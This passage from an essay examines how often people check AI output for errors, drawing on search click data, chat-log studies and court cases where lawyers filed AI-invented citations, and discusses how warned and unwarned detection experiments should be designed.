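People might check a summary without clicking on a source, by searching again or going straight to a website they trust, but the records don't show why people did either. Long questions were also more likely to produce a summary, and people may need fewer clicks to settle those even without one.

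The 1% is a share of visits, so it can be consistent with the 75% of people who told Kelley and colleagues that they check. If three-quarters of people each followed up one summary in 75, and everyone searched equally often, people would click on sources in exactly 1% of visits. Those three-quarters could truthfully say that they sometimes check, but they would still leave nearly every flawed summary unchecked unless they were very good at choosing which ones to follow up.

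Chat logs come closer to the case of the student with the tutor. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used the company's AI model Claude to classify 9,830 conversations that people had with Claude during one week in January. In about 12% of them, Claude produced something like a document, an app or a piece of code. Users in those conversations were 14.5 percentage points more likely to specify a format at the outset, but 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

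Anthropic suggests that people may not question polished work because it looks finished. It also suggests that users may have tested their code or shown a draft to a colleague, which the logs would not record. The sample included only conversations with several exchanges, so it excludes any student who asks only one question and copies the answer.

We can't tell from either dataset how many flaws people noticed, because nobody knows which answers were wrong. Someone who reads a correct summary and moves on isn't being careless. But the records suggest that people seldom set out to evaluate an answer, at least when they search, whereas participants in an experiment who rate every answer for accuracy have to evaluate each one.

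### Does knowing that AI errs count as a warning?

Researchers disagree, mostly implicitly, about what this means for experiments. In their review, Blanchard and colleagues come closest to arguing that unprompted use is the valid test. People who consult an organization's chatbot are usually trying to get something done, such as finding out about a reservation, and aren't checking whether each claim is true. Blanchard and colleagues therefore consider standard misinformation experiments an uncertain guide to such users and call for studies in real settings. Parsons and colleagues similarly concluded that people who know a study is about phishing may not represent real users.

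One could reply that a participant who had never considered that AI might make mistakes would be as unusual as one who had been warned about them a minute ago. By 2025, seven in ten Americans expected AI to make mistakes, and ChatGPT shows its users a disclaimer saying that it can.

The survey supports this reply, but Kelley and colleagues, three of whom work at Google, use it to advise companies not to keep repeating vague warnings to people who already know AI can be wrong. Respondents who were shown sample notices liked reminders to double-check results but did not like being reminded that AI makes mistakes.

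The reply is right about who should take part in a study, but forewarned detection still doesn't measure ordinary use. People can believe that AI makes mistakes without thinking of it as they read. The physicists in the story experiment knew that rivers don't flow up mountains, yet nearly all of them let it pass until somebody told them to search. Truth-default theory also holds that doubt needs a trigger, and a belief formed months ago may not be one.

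So participants in an unprompted study can already know that AI makes errors. Researchers can show them the usual disclaimer and add no other warning, but can't easily give them a history with the product. Theta, the invented AI system in Kim's experiment, was new to everyone who used it. Regular users of a chatbot may have had months of good answers, so they could be less watchful than unwarned participants in a laboratory. They could also be more watchful if they are reading about their own medication rather than a stranger's.

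A third view is that the right condition depends on the reader's role. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 applies a similar idea to lawyers' duties. According to the legal data company Vaquill, how much a lawyer must check under the opinion depends on which AI tool they used and for what. The argument for extending this idea to experiments isn't the association's, but it fits the reasons people gave in the survey, where someone preparing work for a client checked and someone playing with a chatbot didn't.

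A role determines what people ought to do, but they may not do it. If professionals with a duty to verify always did so, a study that tells participants to look for flaws would predict their performance well, but court records show that some don't verify.

### Lawyers who cite invented cases

In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. The programmer Simon Willison hoped at the time that the publicity would "inoculate" other professionals against the same mistake, but in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) he called that assumption naive.

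By then the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had started a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in December 2025. Blanchard and colleagues cite a count of 1,434 from mid-May 2026, and Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gives 2,334 by late November.

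Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, reports that most of the people in these cases were representing themselves, though more than 800 of the decisions involved licensed lawyers. People without a lawyer are more like the beginner with the statistics tutor. They have no legal training, and Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, write that they often don't know AI can invent a case.

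Some of the lawyers, however, had received a warning about as direct as a warning can be:

- In Alabama, a lawyer who learned that one filing cited a made-up precedent promised not to do it again. According to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, a judge noted that the lawyer then cited nonexistent cases "at the end of the very next sentence".
- In New York, opposing counsel pointed out that a brief cited six cases that didn't exist. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, an article from the state bar association, reports that the next papers from the same side cited more of them. The total reached 23.
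- Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee of a firm that had trained more than 200 employees. After learning that some quotations in a filing were false, this lawyer removed the quotation marks and left the inaccurate account of the cases in place.

Not every lawyer in the database knew the risk. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases involving lawyers, up to October 2025, and found that in many of them the lawyer had not understood that AI tools can produce inaccurate results. About 90% of the firms were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, one of them in four within 30 days, though some of those filings may have predated the first rebuke.

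People may also not think of a warning about chatbots when they see AI text somewhere else. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a *Guardian* report about a senior crown prosecutor in England who cited an imaginary case. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI response during an internet search. A lawyer who would never ask a chatbot for a precedent could still take one from an AI response in a search.

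An invented case is unusually easy to catch, which makes these failures more informative than a missed error about p-values. The nonprofit Free Law Project, where Hicks's article appeared, offers a free tool that finds the case for a citation, if there is one, and using it takes no insight into the law. Other errors take more work to catch. Someone has to read a real case to find out whether it supports the point, and lawyers use a service called a citator to find out whether a later court has overturned it. The lawyers who filed invented cases could have found the flaw, but they either didn't check or checked badly.

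Lack of time is a common excuse for not checking AI output, according to Liu and colleagues. A Boston University experiment described in Scientific American gives it some support. The researchers told students that ChatGPT tends to summarize academic sources inaccurately and performs poorly on complex math, then had them use it for both under time limits meant to resemble real deadlines. The warning about summaries made students significantly more likely to verify them, but the warning about math had no significant effect. Some students said they trusted AI's math, and some said the time limit had affected how often they checked. Both warnings were specific, so people can fail to check even when they know where errors are likely.

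Liu and colleagues point out that when the person filing a document doesn't check it, the opposing lawyer, the judge's clerks or the judge must do so. The opposing lawyer's position is close to the instructed-search condition, since finding a rival's mistake helps the client. In the New York case, opposing counsel noticed the six missing cases. A lawyer trying to defeat a brief can therefore find errors that a similarly trained lawyer trying to get it filed would miss.

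### What the database leaves out

The database lists failures and leaves out successful checks. If a lawyer asks an AI tool for a precedent, looks it up, finds nothing and deletes it, no court record shows the invented case. Suppose AI tools gave 1,000 lawyers an invented case and 990 caught it. Ten bad filings would reach the courts, the same number as if 20 lawyers got an invented case and half caught it. The database would look the same, although the detection rate would be 99% in the first situation and 50% in the second.

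Clio sells software to law firms. Its *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* divides the American entries by the 40 million cases filed since the start of 2023 and gets about one entry per 41,000 cases. By that measure the problem is rare, and Charlotin also thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. But the figure doesn't measure how often checking fails, because many of the 40 million cases presumably involved no AI and, as Clio acknowledges, the count leaves out invented citations that nobody caught.

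Changes over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. Vaquill counted 14 American entries involving lawyers for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to October. Lawyers were also using AI more, so publicity about the Manhattan case could have prevented many bad filings even as the total rose.

The worldwide quarterly total has since started to fall. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin largely credits better AI tools. If that is right, lawyers have fewer errors to catch and may not be checking any more than before. Some of the drop may be temporary, because Charlotin adds decisions as they come to light. In the spring, Charlotin estimated the recent pace at 350 to 400 cases a quarter, below the current first-quarter figure.

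The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, cites a federal appeals court that observed that the problem is now often false quotations or false statements of law. If opponents and judges miss more of these, the count will fall even if lawyers file just as many.

The court cases therefore show that some professionals don't check AI output even when they have been warned and have a professional duty to check it. But the cases can't show how often this happens among warned professionals.

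### Matching the condition to the reader

The reader's role helps researchers choose a condition, as long as they also copy the circumstances in which people in that role work.

| Reader | Closest condition | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| A student doing homework, or someone with a question at home | No mention of errors except the usual disclaimer | How many flaws do people notice in ordinary use? |
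| Someone who has just caught the AI in a mistake | A general warning immediately before reading | How much does fresh suspicion help? |
| A lawyer or doctor who answers for the result | Training some time earlier, then normal work with a deadline and access to sources | How often does a duty to check lead to a successful check? |
| A reviewer whose job is to find faults | Instructed search | How many flaws can a person find using this explanation? |

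Most of the warning experiments described earlier fit the second row. Their participants read the warning minutes before the material, whereas a lawyer's training may be a year old, so the results could easily overstate how alert trained professionals are. Testing the third row properly would mean training people, waiting, and then giving them real work with a planted error, which is expensive and, in law or medicine, hard to do safely.

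The rows describe situations more than kinds of people. A lawyer belongs in the first row when asking a chatbot to plan a vacation, and a student belongs in the last row when grading a classmate's AI-assisted essay.

### When a forewarned score sets a ceiling

Forewarned studies are easier to run than unprompted ones, so developers often have only a forewarned score. The forewarned hit rate can still serve as an upper bound on the spontaneous one if everyone who would notice a flaw unprompted would also notice it after a warning.

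This is most useful when the score is low. If only 30% of warned students find the false sentence about the p-value, no more than about 30% of similar students should find it without a warning, so the developer already knows that most users would miss it. Because of sampling error, an observed 30% among 100 students is compatible with a true rate of nearly 40%, so the top of the margin of error is a safer ceiling.

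A high score is much less informative. In the security study by Braz and colleagues, developers told to focus on security were about fifteen times as likely as the others to find the password in the error log, but only about three times as likely to find the outdated method of protecting passwords. So no standard reduction would turn a forewarned score into an estimate of spontaneous detection.

The ceiling also holds only if warned and unwarned readers see the same flaws, know as much about the subject, and have the same time and sources. Results from people given ten minutes and no textbook don't limit what a student might discover over a week, when the homework comes back marked wrong. Nor do beginners' scores limit what experts would notice. Detection must also be counted the same way for both groups, which the Tom Cruise deepfake study didn't do.

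Even in a fair comparison, a warning could occasionally make people miss a flaw they would have noticed while simply trying to understand the text. They might skim an explanation they no longer trust, or look for the wrong kind of error, as the developers reviewing the vacation software may have done. A small unwarned group would show the developer whether this was happening and how far below the ceiling ordinary users are.
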